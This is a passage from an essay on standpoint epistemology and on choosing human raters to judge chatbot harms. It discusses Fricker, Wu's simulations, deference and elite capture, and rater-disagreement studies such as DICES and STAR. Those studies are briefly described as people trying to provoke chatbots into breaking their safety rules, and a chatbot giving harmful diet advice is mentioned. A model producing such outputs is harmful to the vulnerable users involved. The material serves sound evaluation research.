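Toole concludes that being marginalized is necessary for some of the advantages but doesn't guarantee them. It is neither necessary nor sufficient for the privilege of a standpoint, since some insiders never do the work of achieving one and some outsiders do. Sharon Maxwell, who exposed Tessa's diet advice, had both lived experience and professional knowledge, so we can't tell from her case which mattered more.

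The comparison with doctors is imperfect because a discussion group has no check comparable to medical exams or seeing whether patients recover. Toole admits that it is hard to say who has achieved a standpoint. She names the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black lesbian feminists active in the 1970s, as a clear case, but leaves the general question to others. She also describes consciousness-raising as a process that removes distortions, so a group that came to share a mistaken belief through discussion would presumably not count as having done it. This does little to help a developer, who has to choose raters before knowing which of them will be right.

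### Harms without a name

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes two ways of wronging people as knowers. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives a speaker too little credit because of prejudice. In hermeneutical injustice ("hermeneutical" means "to do with interpretation"), people can't make sense of their own experience, or explain it to others, because their society has no shared concept for it. Hermeneutical injustice affects some groups more than others because those groups have had less say in which concepts everyone uses.

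Fricker's main example is Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University until the 1970s. She quit after a professor there kept touching her against her will. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had to state on the form why she had left. She had no word for what had happened, so she cited personal reasons, and the office turned her down. Wood later met other women with similar stories, and while planning to speak out in public, they settled on the term "sexual harassment".

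A rating form can fail in the same way. If it has boxes for insults, violence and false statements, a rater who senses danger in the phone-plan answer must either tick a box that doesn't fit or leave them all blank. Anyone who aggregates the forms will take the blank boxes to mean that the rater found the answer harmless. Adding raters won't help, because they all use the same form.

The fix depends on who lacks the word. The survivors in the abuse study could already describe their fear of escalation, so a comment box was enough to record it, and the developer could then add a category to the form. A comment box would have helped Wood much less, because she needed to talk to other women before she had the word, and raters who work alone have no such opportunity.

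New categories can also be mistaken, because a group may name a real discomfort and still be wrong about its cause. A developer who adds a category to a rating form should therefore check whether the answers raters mark with it go on to hurt anyone.

### Where inquiry should begin

The methodological imperative is a response to such gaps. If powerful people choose the questions, they may never ask about harms they don't face. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of domestic violence. Women who had lived with it and feminists who campaigned against it asked why it was so common and why people so often blamed the victims. Their campaigns helped win legal protection in some countries and encouraged researchers to study the causes of family violence, including violence against children, elderly people and men.

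This thesis needs less support than the inversion thesis, because a question can be valuable even if the person who asks it is often wrong about the answer. For AI testing, it suggests collecting situations in which people have been harmed before writing the scoring criteria. Developers often ask affected people to apply criteria that someone else has already written.

Whose lives should come first depends on the subject, since nobody believes that the most oppressed people in the world are the best guides to every subject. Wylie argues that no social category, including gender, is relevant to every project, and that researchers have to find out which ones matter for theirs. For the phone plan, dependence on a partner's money may matter more than gender.

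### How ignored people can end up better informed

So far the support for inversion has been arguments and examples. Wu (2022), in *Epistemic Advantage on the Margin*, used computer simulations to test whether a group could gain an advantage simply because others ignore what it reports. The paper is also the first chapter of Wu's dissertation, *Those Who Know Better* (2023).

There is some evidence that people do listen in this one-sided way. In Meera Deo's study of American law professors, which Wu cites, one woman had counted more than ten times when colleagues responded to her suggestion with silence and then praised a man for repeating it. People with less power can rarely risk ignoring their colleagues in return.

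Wu's simulated people, or agents, choose between two options, which could be two medical treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is better and works, say, 60% of the time, but the agents know only that its success rate is either 60% or 40%. Each agent starts with a random level of confidence that B is the better treatment. Every round then has three steps:

1. Agents who are more than 50% confident in B test B. The others test A, which teaches them nothing about B.
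2. All the agents report their results. Members of the marginalized group take every report into account, while members of the dominant group ignore reports from the marginalized group.
3. The agents update their confidence with Bayes' rule. Each success with B multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds.

A small example shows how being ignored can help. Six agents, three in each group, all start out 70% confident in B, and each tests it once. By bad luck, all three marginalized agents see B fail, while one dominant agent sees it succeed and the other two see it fail.

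If everybody listened to everybody, all six would count five failures and one success. Their confidence would drop to 32% and they would all switch to A. Nobody would test B again, so they would never discover their mistake.

With one-sided listening, the dominant agents count only their own three results, so they remain 61% confident in B and keep testing it. The marginalized agents have heard all the bad results and switch to A, but they still hear what the dominant group finds. Once those later results include two more successes than failures, the marginalized agents' confidence in B rises above 50% again and they return to it, so they benefit from the dominant group's failure to listen.

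Wu ran 10,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with between 3 and 18 agents. A simulation could end with everyone convinced that B is better, everyone giving up on B, or only the marginalized group convinced. The dominant group can't remain the only one convinced, because the marginalized agents would keep hearing about its successes. It follows from the rules that the marginalized group finds the truth at least as often as the dominant group.

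Less obviously, the marginalized group also found the truth more often than a community in which everyone listened, except when the problem was easy enough to solve in about three rounds. The dominant group and the community as a whole did worse than they would have if everyone had listened, so the model doesn't support ignoring anyone.

Wu also tried two variations. In the first, the dominant group discounted the marginalized group's reports instead of ignoring them. The two groups then found the truth equally often, but the marginalized group found it sooner. In the second, agents had more contacts inside their own group than outside it. The marginalized group still found the truth more often, even if its members had fewer contacts overall, but it was not always faster.

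These results depend on several assumptions. The most important is that the marginalized group hears what the dominant group learns. The philosopher Kevin Zollman, commenting on Wu's *Modeling Injustice in Epistemic Networks*, notes that the model doesn't apply to people who have been shut out of education and so never see that evidence. Wu also assumes that testing one option reveals nothing about the other. Without this assumption, Wu expects the whole community would eventually find the truth, though the marginalized group would probably still be faster. The model also assumes that both groups face the same problem with the same right answer, but advice to get a new phone plan can be good for one person and dangerous for another.

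The model also leaves out lived experience. The two groups start with the same abilities, face the same risks, and differ only in whose reports they use. The model therefore supports inversion but not the claim that living through something reveals what outsiders miss, and Wu acknowledges that Hartsock had a different mechanism in mind. The model doesn't closely resemble ordinary rating work either, since raters seldom learn whether the advice they approved helped or hurt anyone. It might better fit a community of patients who have heard their doctors' advice for years and know how it turned out for one another.

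### What feelings can reveal

In *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, Walter and Mossner (2026) return the focus to lived experience, arguing that an emotion can reveal a fact before the person who feels it can explain it. For example, a woman who receives a sexist compliment may believe she should be flattered but feel uneasy. The philosopher Alison Jaggar calls such reactions "outlaw emotions" because they conflict with what people think they are supposed to feel. The woman's unease gives her a reason to reconsider what was said. Maxwell's alarm at Tessa's first reply likewise led her to look closer.

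On a weak reading, feelings just make it easier for marginalized people to learn things that others could work out by reasoning. Walter and Mossner defend the stronger view that some of this knowledge can't be fully grasped without the feeling. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Goldie, in which someone knows from the temperature and the thickness of the ice that a frozen lake is dangerous, then slips and hears the ice crack. The danger is the same, but the person now thinks of it in a new way.

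This matters for oversight only if it changes which failures a person recognizes, and Walter and Mossner argue that it does. They imagine someone who has never experienced sexual harassment and has learned from others that groping, catcalling and standing too close are typical forms of it. The learner then sees a man look at a woman's chest a moment too long and adds that to the list. But new cases keep appearing, such as a man telling a woman to use her nice smile more often, or a senior woman joking at a team lunch about a junior colleague's lips while nobody reacts. The list is never complete, because the same words can be harassment in one setting and flirtation in another, depending partly on how the person on the receiving end experiences them. Walter and Mossner say that people who have lived with harassment recognize the whole pattern instead of learning it one example at a time.

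This is a good explanation of why detailed rating criteria miss new kinds of failure. But Walter and Mossner support it with imagined cases and personal accounts, and they don't compare how accurately people with and without the experience judge the same incidents. They also accept that feelings can mislead and that members of the same group may disagree about whether a remark was an insult.

A feeling, like a suspicious phrase, is evidence of danger only if it is more common with dangerous answers than with harmless ones. A rater who feels alarm at 90% of each kind learns nothing from it. Researchers could test whether raters' alarm is informative by recording their reactions to answers whose consequences the researchers already know.

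Even if the alarm proved accurate, outsiders might be able to acquire it. Walter and Mossner's learner can rely only on testimony and a growing list, but critics of the strong view, such as Lidal Dror and Tilton, think outsiders can learn much more than that.

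## Whether an outsider can learn to see the failure

A developer can train the raters it already has if outsiders can learn to recognize the failures they now miss. Otherwise, it will always depend on people who have lived through the situation.

### The strong disadvantage thesis

Tilton uses the name "strong epistemic disadvantage thesis" for the pessimistic view that people in a dominant social position face strong, substantive limits on what they can know about oppression that others suffer. The limits are strong because no amount of effort removes them, and substantive because they apply to important matters as well as details. The thesis allows that many marginalized people may lack this knowledge too, but it implies that nobody else can have it.

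Tilton's example is the philosopher Kate Manne, whose book *Down Girl* (2018) aims to explain how misogyny keeps all women in their place. Manne concentrates on straight, white women who are not transgender, because she believes someone as privileged as she is would inevitably do a bad job of writing about other women.

Tilton reconstructs the argument for the thesis in three steps:

1. Only people in a marginalized position can achieve the corresponding standpoint.
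2. People without that standpoint face strong, substantive limits on what they can know.
3. So socially dominant people face those limits.

Standpoint theorists have defended both premises. Sharon Crasnow wrote in 2008 that marginalization is necessary but not sufficient for the privilege of a standpoint. Collins held that Black women's shared experiences give them an "angle of vision" that other people can't have. Hartsock thought that even well-intentioned people in some social positions can't see how society really works, which supports both premises. Harding believed that the most critical assessments of society are possible only from marginalized standpoints, but she also said that men can reach a feminist standpoint.

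Tilton agrees with Harding that outsiders can achieve the standpoint, and her main evidence is a comparison of two white feminists. In 1975 Susan Brownmiller argued that rape was a means of social control and not just random violence. But she also repeated the racist myth that Black men are especially likely to rape, as Angela Davis pointed out. Gerda Lerner had attacked the same myth in print in 1972 and explained how it harmed Black women as well. Being white made Brownmiller's mistake more likely but not unavoidable.

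One counterexample refutes the claim that escape is impossible, but it doesn't show how many people escape. Lerner wrote that Black women had seen the connection very clearly, so she may well have learned it from them rather than working it out alone.

Tilton also uses an argument from Harding and the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus. Women's lives differ so much that any woman who thinks about women in general already has to understand lives unlike her own. If she can do that, it is hard to see why a man couldn't. Similarly, among the survivors who rated the phone-plan advice, those who pay the phone bill have to learn from other survivors what can happen when the partner pays it.

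Tilton's political objection is that the thesis gives privileged people an excuse, since nobody can blame them for not knowing what they can't know. This is a good reason to hope the thesis is false, but it doesn't show that it is. Her appeal to the philosopher Charles Mills is more relevant to whether the thesis is true. Mills argued that white people actively maintain their ignorance of racism, and if ignorance takes work to maintain, people can presumably escape it.

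Even so, Tilton thinks outsiders start at a large disadvantage. Marginalized people keep meeting stereotypes that don't fit what they know about themselves, which gives them evidence that the stereotypes are false and a motive to find a better account. Outsiders get less of this evidence, and what they see can mislead them, because people with little power often hide what they think. For example, a friend who visits a couple may see a calm home because the frightened partner has learned not to argue in front of guests.

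### What Mary and Jane are missing

The philosopher Lidal Dror reached a similar conclusion in 2023. Dror argued that oppressed people tend to know more about oppression because they have more relevant evidence and more reason to look for it, but that other people can in principle get both. The advantage therefore depends on how people happen to live and what they take the trouble to find out. According to Walter and Mossner, Dror even considers historians and social scientists the best placed to understand oppression, since they can study it systematically. Dror had already argued in *Oppression, False Consciousness, and Emancipation* (2021) that ideology can distort how oppressed people see their own situation.

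Dror's argument adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who knows every scientific fact about colour vision but has never seen red. When she first sees a red rose, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Dror's version is about Jane, a white expert on anti-Black oppression in the United States. Jane knows every fact about it that she could learn without being Black. Dror agrees that Jane doesn't know how the oppression feels, but denies that feeling it would much improve her understanding of how racism works.

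The example is less conclusive than it seems. Jane knows every fact an outsider could learn, but critics can still ask whether there are important facts an outsider couldn't learn. A real rater also knows far less than Jane, so we can infer little from her case about what that rater will notice.

Dror makes an exception for claims that are true partly because of how someone feels. Vanello (2025) explains and criticises this exception in *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*. Someone hurt by a remark is in the best position to know it, but once they say so, other people can treat the report as evidence. For Dror, what matters is that the remark hurt, and perhaps how much, but not exactly what the hurt was like. A bereaved reader may be the first to know that a chatbot's condolence felt dismissive, but the developer can rewrite it after hearing this.

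Vanello objects that this account reduces people who suffer wrongs to detectors of those wrongs. Vanello's alternative builds on the philosopher Laurie Paul's idea of a transformative experience, such as having a first child. Such an experience teaches people what it is like, which they could not have learned any other way, and it can also change how they see themselves. Vanello thinks that suffering a serious wrong can do both. Carmita Wood, who left Cornell after a professor harassed her, had to come to see herself as someone to whom this had happened, which was painful. That pain was part of what made the harassment wrong, and only people who have gone through something similar fully understand that part. For the same reason, Vanello thinks, a historian's account can't simply replace a Holocaust survivor's testimony.

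Yet Vanello concedes that people without the experience can still learn to identify subtle forms of a wrong, recognize it in new settings and justify their beliefs about it.

The philosopher David Lewis explained Mary's gain differently. According to his ability hypothesis, she learns no new fact when she sees red, but gains the ability to imagine it, remember it and recognize it by sight. This seems to favour raters with lived experience, since a rater's job is to recognize failures. But Mary could already identify red objects by measuring the light they reflect. Seeing red gave her a quicker method that needs no equipment. Outsiders probably have a method as reliable as Mary's measurements for some kinds of failure but not for others.

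### Recognition without the feeling

A strict case for using only raters with lived experience would go like this:

1. To recognize certain failures, a rater has to know what the relevant experience is like.
2. Only people who have had the experience know what it is like.
3. So a rater who hasn't had it can't recognize those failures.

It is plausible, if perhaps too strict, to claim that only people who have had an experience know what it is like. *Phenomenal knowledge, imagination, and hermeneutical injustice* (Fürst, 2024) examines how far imagination can help. On Fürst's view, as Walter and Mossner describe it, only the experience gives the best knowledge, but a similar experience can give a second-best version. A woman who has been disbelieved because she is a woman may be able to imagine what it is like for an asylum seeker whom nobody believes. Walter and Mossner reply that she is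 drawing on her own experience of oppression, and that the most privileged people have nothing comparable to draw on.

The claim that recognition requires this knowledge is much easier to attack. A doctor who has never had appendicitis can recognize it, having learned in training where the pain occurs and how it develops, and surgery can later show whether the diagnosis was right. The doctor still asks how bad the pain is, because the patient knows that better. In a social example from Vanello, someone who has never experienced sexual harassment sees a man on a bus rubbing himself against a woman, immediately understands what he is doing and calls it out.

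The study of chatbots and abuse is evidence that outsiders can learn to see the failure. Its graders noticed the missing warning about escalation without having experienced partner violence, though those who worked with survivors had probably learned some of what they knew from them. Vanello distinguishes producing a concept from acquiring it. Wood and the women she met had to produce the concept of sexual harassment, but anyone can now learn and use it. Similarly, someone may have to live through a danger before others hear of it, but that doesn't mean every rater must.

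Walter and Mossner accept that outsiders can use familiar warning signs, such as groping on crowded public transport, but reply that a list of signs is never complete. They also hold that harassment depends partly on how the target experiences it, and cite European Union rules under which sexual behaviour counts as harassment only if it is intimidating, hostile, degrading, humiliating or offensive.

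Insiders also have to infer how a remark will feel to the person who receives it, and that person's feelings are the ones that matter. A survivor who rates a chatbot's reply to a stranger, for example, has to guess how the stranger will take it. The survivor's guess may be much better than an outsider's, but that is a difference of degree, which researchers can measure.

Walter and Mossner also argue that outsiders can't overcome their dependence on insiders by thinking harder. If mathematicians stopped sharing their results, Jane could in principle work them out herself. If Black people stopped describing their experiences, she couldn't work out what they know or have the experiences herself. This shows that Jane has to keep hearing from them, but not that she can't use what they have already told her. A developer with a checklist is in much the same position and has to keep going back to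 people who know what has changed.

The best example on Walter and Mossner's side is a real case, that of the writer Julia Serano. Before her gender transition, she knew that men sexually harassed women, but she assumed they were expressing sexual interest in a rude and adolescent way. She understood it differently once men began to treat her as a woman. Knowing that something happens is evidently not enough to understand what it is. But the transition gave Serano both new feelings and a great deal of new evidence about how men behave, so we can't tell which changed her mind.

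People can also learn through supervised practice, as doctors do when they see many patients and a supervisor corrects their mistakes. Outsiders who trained on hundreds of chatbot answers, with corrections from survivors, might do much better than Walter and Mossner's imagined learner, who has only a growing list. To find out, researchers would have to test them on kinds of harm that the training had not covered.

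### Learning from people who know

Tilton thinks people achieve a standpoint gradually. They can read what marginalized people have written, question stereotypes and talk with the people concerned, who can correct them in a way that a book can't. The philosopher María Lugones proposed a far more demanding method, "world-traveling", in which a person learns another's language, customs and social meanings well enough to understand what it is to be them. Few people have time for that, but Tilton replies that it isn't necessary, because a standpoint requires understanding how oppression works, not sharing another person's point of view.

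Larson (2026), in *Can Allies Achieve Standpoints?*, argues that committed outsiders can gain secondhand moral knowledge with the same content as the firsthand kind. They do so by listening to members of the group and talking with them in ways that help both sides make sense of what happened. For example, a volunteer on a domestic-abuse helpline could come to know, as well as many survivors do, that asking for a separate phone plan can start a fight. Like Tilton, Larson says that nobody gains this knowledge without work.

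Learners may overestimate what they have learned. The philosopher Mariana Ortega uses the phrase "loving, knowing ignorance" for white feminists who read and cite women of colour, sincerely want to understand them and still get them wrong. Because they believe they understand, they have little reason to check. A rater who has just finished a course on domestic abuse might likewise stop asking for second opinions. A developer could guard against this by including answers that survivors have already judged among those the raters review, then showing raters which dangers they missed.

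### Accepting a judgment without understanding it

Training takes time, so a developer may prefer to accept what people with the experience say. Pearlman and Williams (2022), in *Why You Ought to Defer*, argue that when a member of a marginalized group speaks about their experience of marginalization, outsiders normally have a duty to accept what they say, though other considerations can cancel the duty. In one of their examples, a non-binary person says that marking gender-neutral toilets with mermaids or aliens is harmful. They think the listener should accept this even without hearing the reasons. Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, extends the duty to philosophers, whose work normally calls for a critical stance, but sees trust as the start of a continuing discussion.

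Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, accept some kinds of deference. Most people, for example, believe climate scientists because they lack the time to study the climate, not because they could never understand it. But Tilton and Toole reject habitual deference that assumes outsiders are incapable of understanding. Someone who takes the mermaids down without knowing what was wrong with them can't explain the change to anyone else and is unlikely to notice a similar problem elsewhere. Such deference also leaves the same few people to do all the work of getting things right. Tilton and Toole would instead give marginalized people's testimony special weight on relevant subjects and treat a surprising claim as a reason to find out more.

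Pearlman and Williams's distinction between believing what someone says and acting on it is useful here. If a survivor says an answer is dangerous, a developer can withdraw it the same day and ask for the reasons later. But a rater who will judge thousands of other answers needs the reasons, because survivors will never see most of those answers.

### Choosing whom to believe

Deference works only if the outsider picks the right person to defer to. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Táíwò describes a phone call with Helen, a freelance journalist who offered to give him a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he was a professor and had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood Helen had in mind. He writes that if he had grown up in one, they would probably never have been on the phone.

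Táíwò objects that the people outsiders consult are often unrepresentative for the same reasons they are available. His Nigerian parents could move to the United States because its immigration law favoured skilled workers, and their education and money helped him into advanced classes and then university. Those worst affected by injustice are more likely to be in prison, out of work or without internet access. He calls the result elite capture, meaning that a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources. A developer looking for abuse survivors could easily have this problem, because someone whose partner reads every message can hardly sign up for an online rating panel.

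Táíwò also doubts that suffering teaches people much. In his words, "oppression is not a prep school." He has lived through abuse and come close to death, and he very rarely looks back on such moments as educational.

Táíwò acknowledges that deference is often better than what came before, since the person consulted may well know more than anyone else present. He objects to people settling for deference when they could change who gets into the room.

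Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024) treats group membership as a stand-in for other things that make someone a good source, namely relevant experiences, incentives to understand them and contact with others who know. If an inquirer knows nothing else about two people, it makes sense to ask the one from the oppressed group. Once the inquirer learns what each person has experienced, that information should largely replace group membership as the basis for choosing between them.

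Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people with the relevant experience judge a kind of chatbot answer correctly 90% of the time and people without it 60% of the time.

| Whom the developer asks | Share who have the experience | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random person outside the group | 10% | 63% |
| A random member of the group | 60% | 78% |
| A member who already has contacts at the company | 20% | 66% |
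| Anyone known to have the experience | 100% | 90% |

Choosing a group member at random improves accuracy by 15 percentage points over choosing an outsider. Most of that improvement disappears if the developer asks only members it already knows, which is Táíwò's worry. Asking about experience directly avoids the problem, as long as the developer can reach people who have had the experience.

In practice, the developer doesn't know the 90% figure. Survivors disagree with one another, and if Dror is right about ideology, some misjudge their own situation. An outsider who can't tell which survivor is right about an answer needs other evidence.

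Outsiders can start with the reasons people give, since many failures are hard to notice but easy to understand once someone points them out. Few raters would think of an argument over the phone bill, but almost any of them could follow the explanation. That leaves much less for them to take on trust, mainly how often such arguments happen and how dangerous they become.

Sometimes an independent test can settle whether there has been a failure. Táíwò's example is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. Within a month of the city's switch to a new water source in 2014, residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled alarming. The state's environmental agency, which had fifty trained scientists, said the water was safe, and it later produced a report that left out two contaminated samples. The emergency manager who led the switch was African-American, like many of the residents,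 but this shared identity did not protect them. Residents handed out sampling kits and worked with outside scientists, whose laboratories could show how much lead was in the water and prove the report false.

Chatbot advice can't be checked with a laboratory test, but a developer could safely follow up with users to find out what happened after they received the advice. The developer could then learn whose warnings had come true and rely more on those people in future. This would be slow, and the users harmed most might be the least able to reply.

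Agreement among people with the experience also helps, but less if they all learned from the same source. Ten members of one support group may share a single mistaken explanation, so two survivors who have never met but describe the same danger may provide better evidence.

How much checking a warning needs depends on what the developer plans to do about it. Larson discusses an account of allies by Holly Lawford-Smith and William Tuckwell, who think that an ally, like a good friend, should question a claim instead of deferring when a mistake would have serious consequences. A survivor's mistaken warning does little harm if the developer only adds a sentence about who can see the phone bill, but it could leave someone without help to get away from a violent partner if the developer makes the chatbot refuse all questions about phone plans.

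## What disagreement between raters shows

A survivor's warning often appears in a developer's data as a disagreement, with one rater flagging an answer that four others approved. That rater may know something the others don't. But carelessness or a badly written rule can produce the same labels, so the developer has to find out why the raters disagree before deciding whom to believe.

### Four causes of disagreement

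Suppose a chatbot writes a short story in which a villain mocks immigrants, and a rule forbids the chatbot to promote hatred. Raters might disagree about the story for any of these reasons:

- Error: one rater skims the story and takes the villain's words for the chatbot's own opinion.
- Unclear instructions: the rule doesn't say whether fiction can "promote" hatred, so each rater guesses.
- Different values: one rater thinks any contempt for immigrants does harm, while another thinks readers can cope with a nasty villain.
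- Knowledge that only some raters have: the villain uses a nickname that sounds friendly, but a rater from the group knows it as a slur.

A clearer rule would settle whether fiction counts, but it wouldn't make the first rater read more closely or help anyone understand the nickname.

Instructions can affect ratings in ways their writers don't expect. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which raters were asked either whether an outfit broke a dress code or whether it had the features the code banned. Raters were less likely to say yes to the first question, apparently because they were thinking about the penalty. The paper also cites a survey in which over two-thirds of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, believed that knowing a task's purpose would help them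 with confusing cases.

Raters' comments can reveal reasons for disagreement that their labels don't show. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to rate 1,000 AI-generated images for harm and analysed the 5,372 comments they left. Some raters objected to distorted faces or to images that didn't match the request, problems the safety categories didn't cover. Others found red paint frightening because it looked like blood. Raters also consistently thought the images would harm other people more than themselves. If a form asks only whether an image is harmful, two raters with the same opinion could give different answers because one is judging harm to herself and the other is judging harm to the public.

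It is harder to infer why raters disagree from which labels they disagree on. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reanalyses HateXplain, a collection of social media posts that raters labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Raters disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. On 405 (43%) of 950 disputed posts in the test set, they split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". The paper presents this as evidence that raters draw the line between the two in different places. That may well be true, but a vague definition of hate speech would produce the same pattern, and so would ordinary mistakes if people tend to confuse neighbouring categories. On the other 57% of disputed posts, at least one rater called the post normal, which is a bigger disagreement than one over how bad the post is.

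### Keeping every label

Perspectivism is the view that differences between raters carry information, and that researchers should therefore keep every label instead of combining them into one. They can then train a model to predict how raters will divide on an answer, or to predict each rater's label separately.

Fleisig and colleagues are sympathetic to this approach, and point out that people who work with labelled data confuse two meanings of "bias". A rater is statistically biased if their labels are far from the average, and socially biased if they are prejudiced. When four raters miss the slur in the story and the fifth flags it, the fifth is right despite being statistically biased.

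However, a developer who keeps every label also keeps the mistaken ones. A model trained to predict that one rater in five will object will treat a careless click and an informed judgment alike. Fleisig and colleagues warn that perspectivist methods will see limited use until researchers can check label quality without throwing out disagreement.

They also criticise perspectivist work for often assuming that demographics explain why raters differ. In one of their examples, Venezuelan workers appeared to make mistakes when labelling images because some Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects from their English translations. Questions about age or gender would not have revealed this. They also object that researchers often don't state their own standards. It is reasonable to label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat", and somebody has to set similar limits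 for hate speech.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest asking raters to judge some items twice, then comparing each rater's answers with their own earlier ones instead of with other raters'. Researchers can also include a few items so clear that nobody paying attention could disagree. These checks catch careless raters without penalising unusual opinions, but they don't catch a rater who consistently misses a slur.

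Asking raters for their reasons helps show who recognizes the slur. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, recommend that people who disagree exchange their justifications as well as their judgments. If the fifth rater writes that the nickname is a slur, the others can look it up. They also reject the common belief that disagreement matters only for subjective or political questions. Whether a nickname is a slur is a fact about how people use it, and a majority of raters can be wrong about it.

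### Beliefs and racist posts

Researchers have tried to find out which raters disagree, and with whom. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people in the United States rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearing but no slurs. The raters then filled in questionnaires about their beliefs.

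Raters' beliefs predicted their ratings of anti-Black posts fairly well. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect opposite one). Raters who thought hate speech does serious harm rated them as more racist, with a correlation of 0.53. Black and white raters didn't differ significantly on how racist the posts were, but Black raters found them slightly more offensive, with an average of 3.85 against 3.59 on a five-point scale. That difference amounts to a correlation of only about 0.1, partly because just 13% of the raters were Black.

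The racist-beliefs scale behind these results covers both resentment of minorities and denial that racial inequality exists. The denial is a factual mistake that better information might correct, so a single score mixes values with knowledge, and the results can't show that raters mostly disagree over values. None of the seven belief scales measured whether a rater had experienced racism, so the study also can't show how much experience contributes to the disagreement.

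In a second study, Sap and colleagues had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six raters per post. Conservative raters found the posts in African American English more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. Black and white raters again didn't differ on these posts, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that Black Americans hold varied views of the dialect and that many other people now use it online. Belonging to the group most associated with a dialect evidently doesn't predict well how someone will judge it.

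The researchers also compared the ratings with the scores of Perspective, a widely used commercial system for detecting toxic language. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with the ratings of people low in racist beliefs (0.17), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

### A hundred raters for each conversation

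Most projects use three to five raters per conversation, which is too few to tell an unusual opinion from a mistake. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 people in the United States and had all of them rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each rater answered 16 questions about topics such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" meant the rater considered the conversation unsafe. The researchers removed 19 people for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

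Having so many raters shows how much a small panel's verdict depends on who is picked. Suppose 40 out of 100 raters consider a conversation unsafe. A majority of all 100 would call it safe, but in a panel of three picked at random, the majority would call it unsafe about 35% of the time.

In-house safety specialists also labelled the conversations. One specialist chose each label and a pool of five checked it. Their labels differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of the conversations, with 30% considered unsafe only by the specialists and 4% only by the crowd's majority.

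The specialists judged about 105 conversations unsafe that the crowd judged safe by majority vote. This doesn't prove that the crowd missed a danger, because the specialists also define the guidelines for raters and may have applied the company's rules more strictly. The majority vote also understates the crowd's concern, because it counts a conversation as safe even if 45% of raters objected. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items.

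### Raters from the group under attack

A direct way to look for an experience gap is to compare raters who belong to the group an output concerns (in-group) with raters who don't (out-group). Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) did this at Google DeepMind in *STAR*. They had 225 people try to make a chatbot break its safety rules, which produced 8,360 dialogues. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions specified a target group by race, gender or both.

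Two raters then judged each dialogue on a four-point scale, from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken", and explained their answers. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read both explanations and judged the dialogue too. Raters normally belonged to the target group, but the researchers also assigned some dialogues to outsiders for comparison.

In-group raters judged the hate-speech rule definitely or probably broken in 50% of cases, and out-group raters in 41%. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Only 17% of the dialogues had raters of both kinds, so the two groups mostly judged different dialogues, which could explain some of the gap between them.

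The explanations are more informative than the percentages. Weidinger and colleagues read a sample and found that in-group raters more often flagged indirect references to the group and supposedly positive stereotypes. Out-group raters seemed more likely to flag a dialogue in which the chatbot failed to object to something objectionable the user said, and readier to accept a refusal or disclaimer as a reason to approve a dialogue. A person might recognize an indirect reference from having heard it before. Whether a chatbot has a duty to object is a question about values, or about what the rule means.

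Some raters disagreed because of the instructions. They had different ideas about whether fiction containing stereotypes, as in the story about the villain, broke a rule. Others blamed the attacker instead of the chatbot when the chatbot had been tricked. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.50 across the raters.

The researchers also had insiders make half of the attacks on each group, because they expected insiders to know the relevant insults better. Insiders were no more successful than outsiders at getting the chatbot to break a rule.

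### Why more flags don't prove better detection

Weidinger and colleagues conclude that matching raters to the target group makes the ratings more sensitive. Raters from that group did flag more hate speech, but the percentages don't show that they were better at telling it from harmless dialogue. They might just have flagged doubtful cases more readily.

The table below covers 100 hypothetical dialogues, half of which really break the rule. Its overall flagging rates match those for hate speech in STAR, and the other figures are invented.

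| Raters | Failures caught | Harmless dialogues flagged | All dialogues flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 66% | 16% | 41% | 1.4 |
| Insiders with better sensitivity | 82% | 18% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Insiders with only a lower threshold | 76% | 24% | 50% | 1.4 |
| Insiders with worse sensitivity | 70% | 30% | 50% | 1.0 |

The last column, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures sensitivity. It comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that every dialogue gives a rater some impression of danger. The impression is stronger on average for failures than for harmless dialogues, but the two overlap. The rater flags whatever exceeds a personal cut-off, which is the threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impression from failures and the average from harmless dialogues, in standard deviations:

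d′ = z(share of failures flagged) − z(share of harmless dialogues flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. For the outsiders, z is 0.41 for the failures and −0.99 for the harmless dialogues, so d′ is 0.41 − (−0.99) = 1.4. Someone who flagged both kinds equally often would have a d′ of 0.

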